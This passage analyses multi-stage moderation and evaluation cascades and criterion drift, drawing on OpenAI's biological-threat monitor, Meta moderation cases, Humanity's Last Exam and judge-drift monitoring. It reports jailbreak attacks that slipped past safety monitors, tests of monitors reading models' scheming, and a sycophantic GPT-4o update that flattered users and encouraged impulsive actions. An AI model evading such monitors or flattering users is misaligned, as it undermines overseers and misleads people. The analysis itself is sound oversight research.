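OpenAI's monitor for biological threats is a gate like the one in the opening section, with a fast topic classifier in front of a reasoning model that looks for threats. A perfect topic filter would pass every threat to the reasoning model, because every request for help with a biological weapon is also about biology. TikTok's router has no such guarantee, since a video can break a policy without resembling any earlier violation.

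OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives figures for both stages:

| Stage | What it had to recognize | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | Conversations about biology | 96.0% | 73.7% |
| Reasoning monitor | Dangerous biological content, on difficult examples | 83.8% | 64.7% |

Multiplying the two recalls gives 80%, but this is not the recall of the cascade, because OpenAI measured the share of all biology conversations that the topic classifier passes on, rather than the share of dangerous ones. The classifier may pass on nearly all dangerous conversations if they are usually unmistakable as biology, or fewer than 96% if the people making the requests avoid obvious terms.

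The second figure, 83.8%, by contrast, probably understates the reasoning monitor's recall on ordinary dangerous requests. OpenAI tested the monitor on deliberately hard material, including attacks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high and low risk. The monitor also scans the user's messages, the agent's use of outside tools and the final answer, so a conversation that the topic classifier misses at one point may still be caught at another.

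Both figures come from tests of an earlier product, ChatGPT agent. OpenAI did not repeat the tests for GPT-5 because the monitoring models were the same. Reusing the results is reasonable if the two products receive similar requests and give similar answers, but a monitor's recall can change when the outputs it checks are written differently.

Participants in a competition run by the security company Gray Swan submitted 277 attacks that had succeeded against GPT-5's own training. OpenAI sorted them into six types, reviewed ten examples of each, and found that the monitor would have blocked 58 of the 60. It said its grading rubric had wrongly counted the other two answers as harmful. That may be correct, but the conclusion depends on whether the reviewers preferred the rubric's standard or the monitor's. In a separate test, the UK AI Security Institute found one attack that got past every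 layer, which OpenAI was fixing when it published the results.

The company also lists "policy gray areas" among the remaining risks, because experts do not fully agree on which dual-use research it should restrict. Making either stage more accurate would not resolve that disagreement.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) describes a new monitor that extends the same design to cybersecurity, but gives no recall for either stage. Filtering by topic may be harder in cybersecurity, since much ordinary programming touches on security.

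### What operators' own figures can show

Auto mode caught 83% of real overeager actions, and OpenAI's reasoning monitor caught 83.8% of dangerous biological content. These rates can't be used to compare the companies because the test cases were selected differently. Auto mode was tested on incidents that employees had noticed during their work, while the test of OpenAI's monitor included attacks chosen because an earlier monitor had failed on them.

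Comparisons within one system are more trustworthy. Anthropic ran both arrangements of auto mode's classifier on the same actions, so the second stage did release some that the first had caught, even if the sample was unrepresentative. TikTok's live experiment shows that recall rose, but not how high it is. Anthropic also seems to have reported its results less selectively, since it published a miss rate that more than doubled between the stages, while TikTok's figures include no miss rate for the router.

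Counts of blocked requests are harder to interpret. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the cybersecurity safeguards on the company's flagship model block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those on earlier models. Better detection, a broader criterion, or a rise in attacks could each produce such an increase. OpenAI describes the new approach as more conservative and warns that it may obstruct harmless users, so a broader criterion probably accounts for part of the change.

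None of the figures in this section comes from a random audit of live items that the first stage cleared, so they do not show how many violations each first stage misses in daily use. Collected incidents, paid attacks and test sets can reveal particular weaknesses, but they contain only violations that someone noticed, attempted or wrote.

Criterion drift can also affect an operator's own measurements. OpenAI regularly tests whether a monitor that reads a model's reasoning can detect the model's misbehaviour. A separate grader judges whether misbehaviour took place, and the test counts a disagreement between the two as a monitoring failure. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored lower than GPT-5 Thinking on a set of scheming tests, which seemed to mean that its reasoning had become harder to monitor.

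OpenAI staff read the disagreements and found that many arose because the monitor and the grader applied different standards. The monitor flagged anything broadly suspicious, while the grader counted only the specific failure the test targeted. When the model attempted something forbidden and then admitted it, the grader still counted this as misconduct, but the monitor sometimes did not flag it. OpenAI concluded that much of the apparent decline might come from this mismatch, and decided to leave the scheming tests out of future system cards until it has corrected the problem.

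## Documented failures in content moderation, benchmark building and model release

Error rates measure the mismatch between two stages. Case reports can trace its history, including who applied which criterion, what passed, and how the problem was discovered. They can't show how common such failures are, because people usually write them only after something has gone wrong. Two of the four cases here come from the Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions. It can't hear every appeal, so it favours cases that could affect many users, matter to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies.

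### A cartoon in an image bank

In September 2020, during protests in Colombia over a police killing, a Facebook user posted a cartoon that imitated the crest of the national police and showed three officers beating someone on the ground. Meta removed it 16 months later, according to the Oversight Board's *Colombian police cartoon* (2022).

Meta removed a cartoon after a human reviewer mistakenly added it to a "Media Matching Service" bank, a collection of images that break Meta's rules, in this case those on criminal organizations. Meta converts each banked image into a hash, a string of data that software uses to recognize copies. Two reviewers must agree before an image is added to a bank under this policy, so if Meta followed its procedure, two people made the same mistake.

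The matching software then searched for copies. Like TikTok's router, it tests resemblance, but here a match led directly to removal. The removals were correct by the software's criterion, since the posts did contain the banked image.

When 215 users appealed, reviewers applied Meta's policies to the cartoon itself and restored 210 of the posts. In the case that reached the Board, Meta upheld the removal but changed its reason from the policy on dangerous organizations to the one on inciting violence. Meta later concluded that the cartoon violated neither policy.

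Each successful appeal restored one post but left the cartoon in the bank. Meta's alert for banked images with many successful appeals went off around the time of the removal. A month later, when the Board raised the case, Meta still had not reviewed the entry. The Board could not establish whether the engineers who received the alert had told the teams responsible for checking the image.

The original mistake was an execution error, since the Board did not find the policies unclear. Once the cartoon was in the bank, however, the mistake became part of the criterion the software applied. This caused criterion drift between two later stages, because the software removed every copy it found while most appeal reviewers decided that the policies allowed the image.

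The 98% success rate applies to appeals about one wrongly banked image, so it doesn't measure the accuracy of the banks in general. Meta barred the Board from publishing the number of removals. If one in fifty affected users appealed, Meta would have removed about 10,750 copies, and successful appeals would have restored only 2% of them. Meta reversed the remaining removals and the penalties on users' accounts after the Board took the case.

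Meta's *Oversight Board Selects a Case Regarding a Comment with a Cartoon*, last updated in June 2023, lists the changes that followed. The most relevant is an "appeals circuit breaker", which pauses enforcement on a group of banked images after a small number of successful appeals, if these make up a reasonable share of the total. Reviewers then look at the images again. Meta expected more of its teams to adopt this feature. Teams already removed images with high appeal rates from some established banks within 48 hours, but Meta declined to set one deadline for all banks.

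Meta also refused to publish error rates for the banks. It argued that figures for one component would mislead, because a later step may correct an earlier step's error. The cartoon case weakens that argument, since the later step reversed 210 removals but left their cause in place. Without error rates, outsiders cannot tell how well the new safeguards work.

A bank can also omit images it should contain. The Oversight Board's *Content Moderation in a New Era for AI and Automation* (2024) compares two AI-made or AI-altered nude images, one resembling an American public figure and the other an Indian one. Meta banked the first after seeing press reports about it. The second had no such coverage, and Meta did not bank it until the Board asked. The reason for removing such images is that the person shown did not consent, but entry to the bank had come to depend on news coverage, which few private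 victims receive.

### A nudity rule without its medical exception

In October 2020, a user in Brazil posted a picture on Instagram to raise awareness of breast cancer. It combined eight photographs of symptoms, five of which showed uncovered nipples. Meta's written standard generally prohibited such nudity but allowed it for educational or medical purposes, including breast cancer awareness.

A classifier trained to detect nudity removed the post automatically. It detected the nudity correctly, but the criterion it applied did not include the exception. The words "breast cancer" appeared in Portuguese at the top of the image, but the system did not account for them. The company restored the post after the Oversight Board selected the case, and the Board then found that the exception covered it.

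The nudity filter's decision alone was enough to remove the post. Such a broad filter would have done much less harm if it had passed posts to a human reviewer, who could have applied the breast cancer exception. Instagram's and Facebook's rules were also inconsistent, so the Oversight Board asked the company to write the exception into Instagram's own guidelines and to state that Facebook's standards take precedence where the two documents differ.

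In response, Meta improved how its systems recognize text and other contextual cues related to breast cancer, and deployed the change in July 2021. According to the Board's 2024 paper, over 30 days in early 2023 the change helped send to human review an additional 2,500 posts that Meta would previously have removed. The paper does not report how many of these posts the reviewers left up, so the number of mistakes avoided is unknown.

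The correction was narrow. Global Freedom of Expression's *Breast Self Exam* (2024) describes a later case under the same nudity standard, in which the Oversight Board recalled its earlier advice to improve text detection and audit the system continuously. In a decision about testicular cancer awareness, the Board returned to another old recommendation, about human review of decisions under this standard. Meta had first said it would assess whether this was feasible, then declined to take further action.

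Meta's written policies were part of the problem in two cases about women's safety, from Brazil and India. In *Board Calls On Meta To Protect Content On Women's Safety*, the Oversight Board overturned both removals and asked Meta to add an awareness-raising exception to its nudity policy. It also found that Meta's internal and public criteria were inconsistent and confused reviewers. A classifier that followed such a policy perfectly could still remove a post that the Board thought Meta should keep, so Meta would have to change the policy before retraining the classifier.

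An appeal that relies on the same kind of score as the original decision is likely to repeat its mistakes. Early in the Israel–Gaza war that began in 2023, Meta lowered the confidence its classifiers needed to remove posts from the region. A classifier then removed a video of a strike at Al-Shifa Hospital, and Meta rejected the user's appeal based on a classifier score, without human review. Meta's Oversight Board overturned the removal.

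### An exam chosen because models failed it

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark of 2,500 very difficult academic questions. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes how its organizers, the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, built it. Contributors submitted each question with an answer and an explanation, and competed for $500,000 in prizes.

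Language models screened the questions first. A question with a short exact answer passed only if every model tested got it wrong, while a multiple-choice question passed if at most one model got it right. About 13,000 questions passed, from more than 70,000 attempts.

This test cannot distinguish a hard question from one with a wrong answer key, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the key is wrong. Suppose contributors submit 2,000 questions, and 100 of them (5%) have wrong keys. If the models fail 15% of the sound questions and 95% of those with wrong keys, 285 sound questions and 95 faulty ones pass the test. Questions with wrong keys then make up 25% of the questions that pass. The overall pass rate in this example is 19%, about the same as the exam's.

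Experts with graduate degrees reviewed the questions next and could have caught these errors, but their rubric focused on whether a question followed the guidelines, and the organizers did not expect them to verify the full solution. Reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question, according to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*. The previous stage had selected for apparent difficulty, which also favored questions with wrong answer keys, and those questions could then pass review.

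A later check had a similar weakness. To find questions that were too easy to look up, the organizers examined those that a model answered correctly with web search but incorrectly without it. If the answer key was wrong, a model that found the true answer online would still be marked incorrect, so this check would tend to miss the faulty question.

The Decoder reports that FutureHouse, which builds AI for science, used human review and AI analysis to estimate that about 29% of the chemistry and biology questions had answers that were wrong or misleading according to published research. FutureHouse released a smaller, vetted set.

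The organizers reported lower figures than the outside audit. Before release, they recruited students from leading American universities to solve two samples of 200 questions in full, and revised the exam after each round. They put the final rate of expert disagreement at 15.4%. A later review of biology, chemistry and health questions, prompted by the audit, found a rate of about 18%.

Much of the gap between 18% and 29% could come from differences in the auditors' rules. The organizers asked several experts about each question and let its author reply. When they counted a question as disputed if a single expert objected, the rate on the same questions rose from 18% to 25%. They also pointed out that some multiple-choice questions ask for the most plausible listed option, whereas some outside reviewers had looked for published support for an open-ended answer. Other questions draw on contributors'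 own laboratory experience, which is hard to check in the literature. These objections are fair, but even an 18% dispute rate is a problem for an exam.

After release, Scale AI offered a bounty for reports of serious errors, and the organizers checked each report, consulting the question's author where appropriate. They also announced HLE-Rolling, a version of the exam with regular corrections and new questions. If new questions have to pass the same difficulty test, however, those with wrong answer keys will still be more likely to pass it.

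In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed the whole exam, accepting 668 questions unchanged, revising 1,143 and leaving 689 as uncertain. Some revisions corrected only the explanation, which does not affect scores, so 1,143 is not a count of wrong answer keys.

The change in scores gives a better estimate of how many faults affected the results. GPT-5.2's score rose by 10 points on the text-only part of the exam and by 38 points on the questions whose wording or answer had changed. If its score on the other questions stayed the same, the changed questions made up about 26% of the text-only questions.

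One exam question was about speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts text and a larger one accepts or rejects it. The question asked how often the larger model would accept the drafts if both models were identical. The original key was "less than 1", because hardware can introduce tiny numerical differences. Zhai and colleagues changed it to "exactly 1", which is correct for the algorithm in theory. Under the original key, a model that gave the theoretical answer would have been marked wrong, and that result would have counted in favor of including the question in the exam.

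All seven models with listed scores did better on the changed questions than on the revised exam as a whole. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 52% on the changed questions and 43% on the whole exam. Many of the changed questions may have only looked difficult because of their faults. The scores could also be higher because Zhai and colleagues used language models to help find errors and propose repairs, which may have moved some answer keys towards the answers that models tend to give. Experts made the final decisions, but we cannot separate the two effects using the published scores.

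Correcting the faults changed the models' scores, but no model overtook another. The gap between Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 shrank from 7 points to 5. The models also seemed less overconfident on the revised questions, because the original exam had penalized them for being confident in some correct answers.

*Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of statistical reasoning in language models, instead treated widespread failure as a reason to check the answer key. When at most one model's answer to a multiple-choice question matched the key, the researchers compared the key with the original exam materials. They found two wrong keys in a high-school exam. *Humanity's Last Exam* could not use the same check because the models had failed nearly all its questions. Its organizers could have looked for questions on which several models gave the same "wrong" answer, although models also share mistakes.

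### A ChatGPT update that users liked

On April 25, 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic. It flattered users, agreed with their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began to withdraw it three days later. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

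OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) traces the fault to training. The company had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and made other changes to memory and data. Each change had looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Small changes can add up without any one of them causing alarm. Suppose a flattering answer scores 0.30 points lower than a candid one on the main signal, and each of three changes adds 0.12 points to the flattering answer's score. After one change, the flattering answer still scores 0.18 points lower, but after all three it scores 0.06 points higher. OpenAI has not published the actual weights, and it called its explanation an early assessment.

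The candidate model then went through several checks before release:

- Automated tests of skills such as mathematics, coding and chat generally looked good.
- Safety tests, which could block a release, focused mostly on direct harm by malicious users.
- Expert testers talked to the model at length. Some said that it felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and did not name sycophancy as the problem.
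- In A/B tests, which compare versions on a small number of real users, people seemed to like the new one.

OpenAI's written standard for its models, the Model Spec, explicitly discourages sycophancy. None of the release tests measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was researching related problems. The testers knew the Model Spec well, so their criterion was probably the closest to it. OpenAI had to choose between the testers' doubts and the favourable numbers, and released the model because users had liked it. Willison (2025), a software developer who writes about AI, considered this decision the biggest mistake.

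The A/B test was also a weak check on this fault. It measured success partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the new reward used. If users tend to rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings makes the model more agreeable, and the more agreeable model scores better on the test. Because the reward and the test shared this criterion, their agreement was little evidence that the model met the Model Spec.

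After release, OpenAI monitored user feedback and internal signals, and by Sunday, April 27, it had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended. It changed the system prompt that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday. It also added sycophancy tests to its release process and promised to treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even if the only evidence is a tester's impression and the metrics look good.

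It's hard to judge how many good updates that last promise will block. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o since May 2024, but it does not report how often testers had vague doubts about a model that turned out to be fine. A veto would stop many good updates if testers feel that something is off about most candidates. If they rarely feel that way, their unease in April was stronger evidence than OpenAI took it to be.

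### Corrections that did not flow back

In each case, someone could have corrected the mistake before it reached the public or soon afterwards. The cases differ in whether that person had the authority to do so and whether the correction changed the stage that caused the problem.

| Case | Could a later stage correct the mistake? | Did the correction reach its source? |
|---|---|---|
| Police cartoon | Yes, for users who appealed | Not until the Board took the case |
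| Breast cancer post | Not before the automatic removal | Yes, for signs of breast cancer awareness |
| *Humanity's Last Exam* | Experts could have, but their task did not include full verification | Yes for individual questions, after release |
| ChatGPT update | Testers had doubts but could not block the release | Yes, after release, with new tests and rules |

Correcting an item does not correct the stage that misjudged it. Meta restored 210 posts on appeal, but these successful appeals did not lead it to remove the cartoon from the bank. If one had, most of the others might have been unnecessary. Similarly, in the exam, repairing a question's answer key does not change the rule for selecting questions.

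A return path needs a record of which earlier decision led to each later verdict, and someone who receives the record and can change the earlier stage. Meta had much of the record, since its alert had connected the successful appeals to the banked image, but it had no dependable way to get the alert from the engineers who received it to the people who could act on it. At OpenAI, the testers' doubts reached the people deciding on the release, who gave more weight to the metrics.

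A return path needs very little evidence to work. Suppose appeal reviewers wrongly restore 10% of posts containing correctly banked images, and their mistakes are independent. Five appeals in a row would then succeed by chance for only one such image in 100,000. At Meta, 210 of 215 appeals over the cartoon succeeded. A circuit breaker set to pause an entry after five successful appeals in a row would have paused the cartoon's entry long before the 215th appeal.

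But such a trigger depends on people appealing. An image that Meta wrongly removes from three accounts may never receive five appeals, and when the system misses a violation, the post's author has no removal to appeal. An operator would therefore also need to randomly audit bank entries and posts that the system left up.

Automatically feeding later verdicts back to earlier stages can also spread an error, as on the health platform. When the Colombian user appealed, Meta decided that the cartoon incited violence. If Meta had automatically copied that verdict into its banks, the cartoon would have been added to a second bank. Requiring several independent reviewers to agree before changing an earlier stage would reduce this risk, as long as they apply the right criterion.

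## When criteria change over time

Corrections sent back to an early stage keep a cascade consistent only while the standard behind them stays the same. But reviewers change their minds as they read, AI companies update the models that serve as judges, and platforms rewrite their policies. Any of these changes can make two stages disagree, even if they agreed when the cascade was built.

### People revise their criteria as they grade

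Shankar and colleagues coined the term "criteria drift" after watching nine practitioners who had built products with language models create automatic checks for a model's output. In the standard task, GPT-3.5-Turbo had read 100 tweets and listed up to three well-known people or things from each, with a sentence about every one and no hashtags. The participants had up to 40 minutes to produce checks for these lists using a tool called EvalGen. In EvalGen, GPT-4 suggests criteria and writes several candidate checks for each. The user meanwhile marks outputs as good or bad, and EvalGen keeps the checks that best match those marks.

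Five participants changed their criteria while marking outputs. They wanted to add criteria when they saw new kinds of bad output, and they reinterpreted existing criteria. Two of them first required every item on a list to be a proper noun, but after seeing how much the lists varied, they wanted to require only that most items be proper nouns. Another participant had to rethink a rule about hashtags after finding that some lists included "#Nike" and others "Nike", and said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

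Participants also interpreted the hashtag rule differently. One wanted the model to leave out Nike if the tweet mentioned it only as a hashtag, while another wanted it to keep the name and drop the symbol. EvalGen gave both the same code, which checked for the symbol, so the results matched only the second participant's grades.

A grader's marks can reflect a standard the grader has already abandoned. One participant twice marked an output as bad, even though they didn't think it was, to be consistent with their earlier marks. A filter trained on such marks would learn the old standard.

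Shankar and colleagues argue that some criteria depend on the outputs people see. People would think to require "mostly proper nouns" only after seeing the model list other things, so replacing the model could change the criteria too. The researchers doubt that criteria would settle with more time, and compare grading to court rulings, where judges keep facing new questions in new cases. A 40-minute session can't test this because it covers only the start, when people know least about the outputs. Reviewers who have read thousands of posts may revise their standards less often.

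### When the filter keeps the old standard

Suppose engineers train a moderation filter on reviewers' decisions from January, and the reviewers' standard later changes. If the reviewers become more lenient, the filter keeps sending them posts that they now clear. This wastes their time, but the rise in false alarms is visible in the records. If the reviewers become stricter about a kind of post that the filter does not flag, they never see those posts, so the records contain no sign of the misses.

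The filter can also keep reviewers from revising their criteria. The EvalGen participants added criteria after seeing new kinds of bad output, but reviewers who work from a filter's output see a new kind only if the filter flags it. Operators need a random sample of unflagged posts to estimate recall, and giving reviewers that sample would also help them notice kinds of bad output that the filter misses.

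A filter also changes how common violations are among the posts reviewers read, which may affect the standard they apply. In the earlier audit example, violations made up about 0.7% of all posts but 20% of flagged ones. *How one block of trials influences the next*, a study of decisions about skin lesions, gives a similar example from radiology, where cancer might appear in 0.5% of breast screening images but far more often in images referred after a suspicious first result. When targets are rare, people usually miss more of them and raise fewer false alarms, largely because they become more reluctant to say a target is present.

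The effect can go the other way. *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* cites work by Levari and colleagues in which people became more willing to report a target as it grew rarer, and notes that the direction depends partly on whether people receive feedback after each answer. In *'Concept creep' in perceptions of mental illness*, participants broadened their idea of mental illness as clear symptoms became less common, though the effects were small. None of these experiments tested content moderators, so they give a reason to re-test reviewers after adjusting a filter but do not predict which way the reviewers' criteria will shift.

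Language models may have a similar tendency. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) varied the share of harmful sentences in a prompt from 5% to 50% and found that models became more inclined to predict harm as the share rose. A judge that reads posts in batches could therefore become stricter when a better filter sends it batches with more violations.

### A changed judge or a worse product

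Companies often rent their judges from an AI provider, which may update the model without telling them. If a chatbot's scores then fall, either the chatbot has become worse or the judge has become stricter. Li (2026), in *Who Drifted*, describes a monitor that tries to tell these apart:

1. A cheap judge scores every item.
2. A strong judge scores a random sample, 30% of items in the main tests. These scores correct the cheap judge's, and the monitor raises a *product alarm* if it finds strong evidence that quality on any topic has fallen more than 0.05 below its normal level, on a scale from 0 to 1.
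3. After every five items, the strong judge also re-scores one item from an anchor set of 200 with frozen human labels. The monitor raises an *anchor alarm* if the gap between the judge's scores and the labels changes.
4. If the anchor alarm comes before the product alarm, or within a set number of items after it (the guard window), the monitor blames the judge. If the product alarm goes off and the window passes without an anchor alarm, it blames the product.

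The method works because changes in the product cannot affect the anchors. The guard window is necessary because a stricter judge also lowers the product's scores, which may set off the product alarm before enough anchors have been re-scored to show that the judge is the cause.

The monitor checks its evidence after every anchor, which would ruin an ordinary statistical test. A test with a 5% risk of a false alarm has a 75% risk if someone repeats it on 27 independent samples, since 1 − 0.95²⁷ ≈ 0.75. Li instead treats each anchor as a bet that the judge has changed. The monitor starts with an imaginary stake of 1 and, when betting that the judge has become stricter, updates it by the rule

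new stake = old stake × [1 + λ(g₀ − g)],

where g is the gap rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, g₀ is its average at the start, and λ is the size of the bet, chosen before the judge scores the anchor. If the judge has not changed, the average multiplier is 1, and the chance that the stake will *ever* reach 100 is at most 1%, however long the monitor runs. With five rubrics and bets in both directions, there are ten stakes, so the total risk of a false anchor alarm is at most 10%.

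Suppose the judge scores every anchor 0.10 lower than before. This lowers g by 0.05, so with λ = 1 the stake grows by 5% per anchor and passes 100 after 95 anchors. At one anchor for every five items, that takes 475 items.

Li tested the monitor on simulated streams of 1,200 items, built from stored scores of either chatbot answers or summaries. In streams with a change, the change began at item 300. One change replaced Gemini 3.1 Pro with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the strong judge, which raised average scores by up to 0.07. The other kept the same model but with instructions to score more strictly and to choose the lower score when in doubt. This lowered most average scores, by up to 0.15 for chatbot answers and 0.23 for summaries.

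| Change to the judge | Runs | Blamed on the judge | Blamed on the product | Not noticed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New model, chatbot answers | 60 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| New model, summaries | 60 | 50 | 0 | 10 |
| Stricter prompt, chatbot answers | 120 | 110 | 10 | 0 |
| Stricter prompt, summaries | 120 | 120 | 0 | 0 |

The new model was more lenient, and the product alarm responds only to falling scores, so the monitor was unlikely to attribute the change to the product by mistake. The stricter prompt is a better test of attribution. For chatbot answers, the monitor wrongly attributed the change to the product in 29 of 120 runs with a guard window of 50 items, and in 10 with the 300-item window used for the table.

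Half of the runs with the stricter prompt also contained a real decline in the product. The monitor gives only one verdict, so in 53 of the 110 successes it reported "judge" even though the product had also become worse. Li designed it this way because a changed judge makes the product alarm unreliable. After a "judge" verdict, an operator should therefore check the judge and then measure the product again, since the product may have declined too.

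With too few anchors, the monitor can report a change in the judge as a change in the product. In a test with a larger, artificial change to the judge, it made this error in none of 60 runs when it re-scored one of 200 anchors after every five items, but in 48 of 60 runs when it re-scored one of 50 anchors after every 20 items.

Li also tried what *Who Drifted* describes as standard industry practice, which is to rerun a test on a rolling window of recent anchors after each new one. This gave false alarms on 75% of the chatbot streams in which nothing had changed, compared with 3% for the betting method. The full monitor costs about 64% as much as running the strong judge on every item. It did less well at its original purpose, catching a real decline in the chatbot in only 41 of 60 runs.

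Li's strong judge samples from the whole stream, so no earlier stage filters its inputs. In a cascade, the operator would have to send the anchors directly to every stage, including anchors that the first stage would normally clear. Comparing each stage's scores with the same human labels would then show which stage's scoring had changed.

### What averages and anchors miss

Checking each topic separately, as the product alarm does, can catch declines that a pooled monitor misses. In one of Li's simulations, the chatbot became less helpful only in creative writing, and the cheap judge did not detect the decline. A monitor that pooled all topics never detected it, whether the strong judge sampled 10%, 20% or 30% of items. A monitor that checked topics separately detected it in about half of the runs at 20% and almost three-quarters at 30%.

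If six topics are equally common and quality falls by 0.24 in one of them, the overall average falls by only 0.04. A monitor that tolerates a fall of 0.05 would not flag this, no matter how much data it had. But checking topics separately requires more tests, which create more chances of a false alarm, so each test must demand stronger evidence.

Li's anchor alarm pools its topics because splitting 200 anchors between them would leave few for each. This makes it weak at detecting a judge that has changed only on one kind of answer, such as those containing code. If 10 of the 200 anchors contain code and the judge now scores them 0.20 lower, the average gap moves by just 0.01. If no anchors contain code, the alarm can't detect the change. The same is true for any kind of item that first appears after the anchor set is frozen.

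The mix of anchors can also distort the measured size of a change. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had older and newer versions of several models grade machine learning research proposals, and compared the results on 48 anchors with those on a larger pool. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 by 0.30 standard deviations on the anchors but by only 0.11 on the pool, where the difference could have been chance. The anchors understated the change between GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, which was 0.45 standard deviations on the anchors and 0.73 on the pool.

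Gemma's average also hid two opposite changes. In the pool, the new version was much stricter on weak proposals and more lenient on strong ones. The result on any set of anchors therefore depends on its mix of weak and strong proposals, and no single adjustment to the pass mark would restore the old standard.

An average can even hide the fact that a judge has almost stopped distinguishing between proposals. Mistral Small 3.2 gave 93% of the pool the same score, and 59% of the proposals in the previous version's top 30% dropped out of the top 30%. It still wrote specific comments on each proposal, so its explanations would have seemed normal to a reader. A cascade that forwarded proposals above a fixed score would have forwarded almost all of them or almost none, depending on whether that score was above the cut-off. The same model did not give such uniform scores to code reviews, so operators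 need to test a new judge on the kind of material their cascade evaluates.

Zhang and Yang propose an audit of about 200 calls before any switch to a new judge. If more than half of the new judge's scores are identical, or it barely separates sound proposals from flawed ones, the operator should not deploy it. If switching judges changes the order of the items more than re-scoring them with the same version does, the operator should re-score the old items or keep the old judge. If only the overall level of the scores has shifted, recalibrating them may be enough. For GPT-5.5, recalibration reduced pass/fail disagreements from 33% to 19%. However, Zhang and Yang settled on the exact thresholds after seeing much of their data, and they tested the finished rule on only two further pairs of models.

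Anchors also go out of date when the policy changes. Suppose a platform bans a kind of post that appears in ten of its anchors, all labelled "acceptable". A judge that applies the ban now disagrees with those ten labels, so the anchor alarm would flag it instead of a judge that ignores the ban. Li recommends relabelling the anchors periodically. The people who relabel them may have drifted too, but an operator can check this by having them relabel some anchors that the new policy does not affect, without showing them the old labels.

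### Policies that reach one stage before another

A judge that reads its policy as text can apply a change immediately, while a trained classifier must first be retrained. *Towards Safer Social Media Platforms* (2025) adds that classifiers can become outdated even when the policy stays the same, as new conspiracy theories and dangerous challenges appear.

Suppose a platform bans a kind of post that appears 500 times a day. Its old filter flags 10% of these posts for other reasons, and retraining the filter takes 30 days. The language model judge that reviews flagged posts applies the ban at once, but it receives only 1,500 of the 15,000 posts that appear in that time, so the other 13,500 stay online.

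In a gate, lifting a ban causes less trouble than adding one, because the old filter only sends the judge some posts that the judge now clears. In a confidence cascade, both changes cause errors, because the first judge's confident verdicts are final and still follow the old policy. Until the first stage is updated, the operator could send every post on the affected topic to the judge that follows the new policy, at extra cost.

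A more lasting solution is a front stage that also takes the policy as input. *CoPE* (Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, 2025) presents a 9-billion-parameter model of this kind. Given any written policy and a text, the model returns a single digit that shows whether the text violates the policy. It answers in under 0.2 seconds on one consumer-grade graphics processor, so it is fast and light enough for an early stage.

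To make CoPE follow the policy instead of a fixed definition of harmful content, the researchers trained it on contradictory examples. The same text might count as hate speech under a strict policy and as acceptable under one that bans only violent threats, so the model could label it correctly only by reading the policy each time.

This training required very clear policies. The researchers had a language model rephrase each draft policy without changing its meaning, then used an automated system to label the same texts under both versions. They read the texts whose labels differed, clarified the policy, and repeated the process until agreement exceeded an F1 of 0.9. Operators could use the same procedure to find ambiguities in a rubric before using it in several stages.

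CoPE's F1 score was 91% on its developers' own hate speech test, compared with 87% for GPT-4o, and the two tied at 84% on an outside benchmark. GPT-4o is an old model, so these results are weak evidence of how CoPE compares with current judges. CoPE scored only 73% on harassment. Most of the test policies were variations on the same basic policies as those in training, so CoPE might do worse on a completely new kind of rule.

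Chakrabarti and colleagues tested CoPE only on English text. CoPE gives no reasons for its verdicts, and its training left out policies that depend on whether a claim is true or what its author intended, such as the health platform's rule against false medical statements. Even if two stages receive a new policy at the same time, they may respond to it differently, as the judges in Weng and colleagues' experiments did when a strict policy became lenient.

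### Changing the precedents

Lu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Case as Judge*, store the policy in a library of past decisions instead. Their system, CaseLaw, comes from the Chinese social network Xiaohongshu. For each new post, one model extracts the main claim and the most suspicious passages, and another converts them into an embedding. The system then finds the 16 most similar cases in the library and assigns the most common label among those that are similar enough. If no case is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the policy changes, moderators relabel the affected cases, and neither model needs retraining.

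The researchers collected 50,000 posts about conflict between men and women, which moderators sorted into four levels of risk. They set aside 5,000 of these for testing and drew the library's cases from another 40,000. A revised policy then introduced exemptions, such as one for factual accounts of one individual's behaviour, and changed the labels of 10,000 posts. CaseLaw's average recall across the four levels barely fell, from 83.9% to 82.8%. Recall fell more for a fine-tuned model, from 76.6% to 65.6%, and for an earlier system that also retrieves examples, from 78.6% to 66.1%.

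CaseLaw's advantage after the change comes partly from fresh human labels. If the revision affected the same share of its 40,000 library cases as of the whole dataset, about 8,000 of them received new labels. The fine-tuned model apparently wasn't retrained, so the experiment shows how much leaving a classifier out of date hurts its performance, but not whether retraining it on the same 8,000 labels would have worked as well.

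On a live platform, moderators would first have to find the affected cases. Lu and colleagues suggest searching by similarity and keyword, but any case the search misses will keep voting under the old policy. CaseLaw can therefore apply the old policy to some posts and the new policy to others, depending on which precedents they resemble. A language model judge at the next stage would have the new policy within minutes, so the two stages' criteria would still differ while moderators worked through the library.

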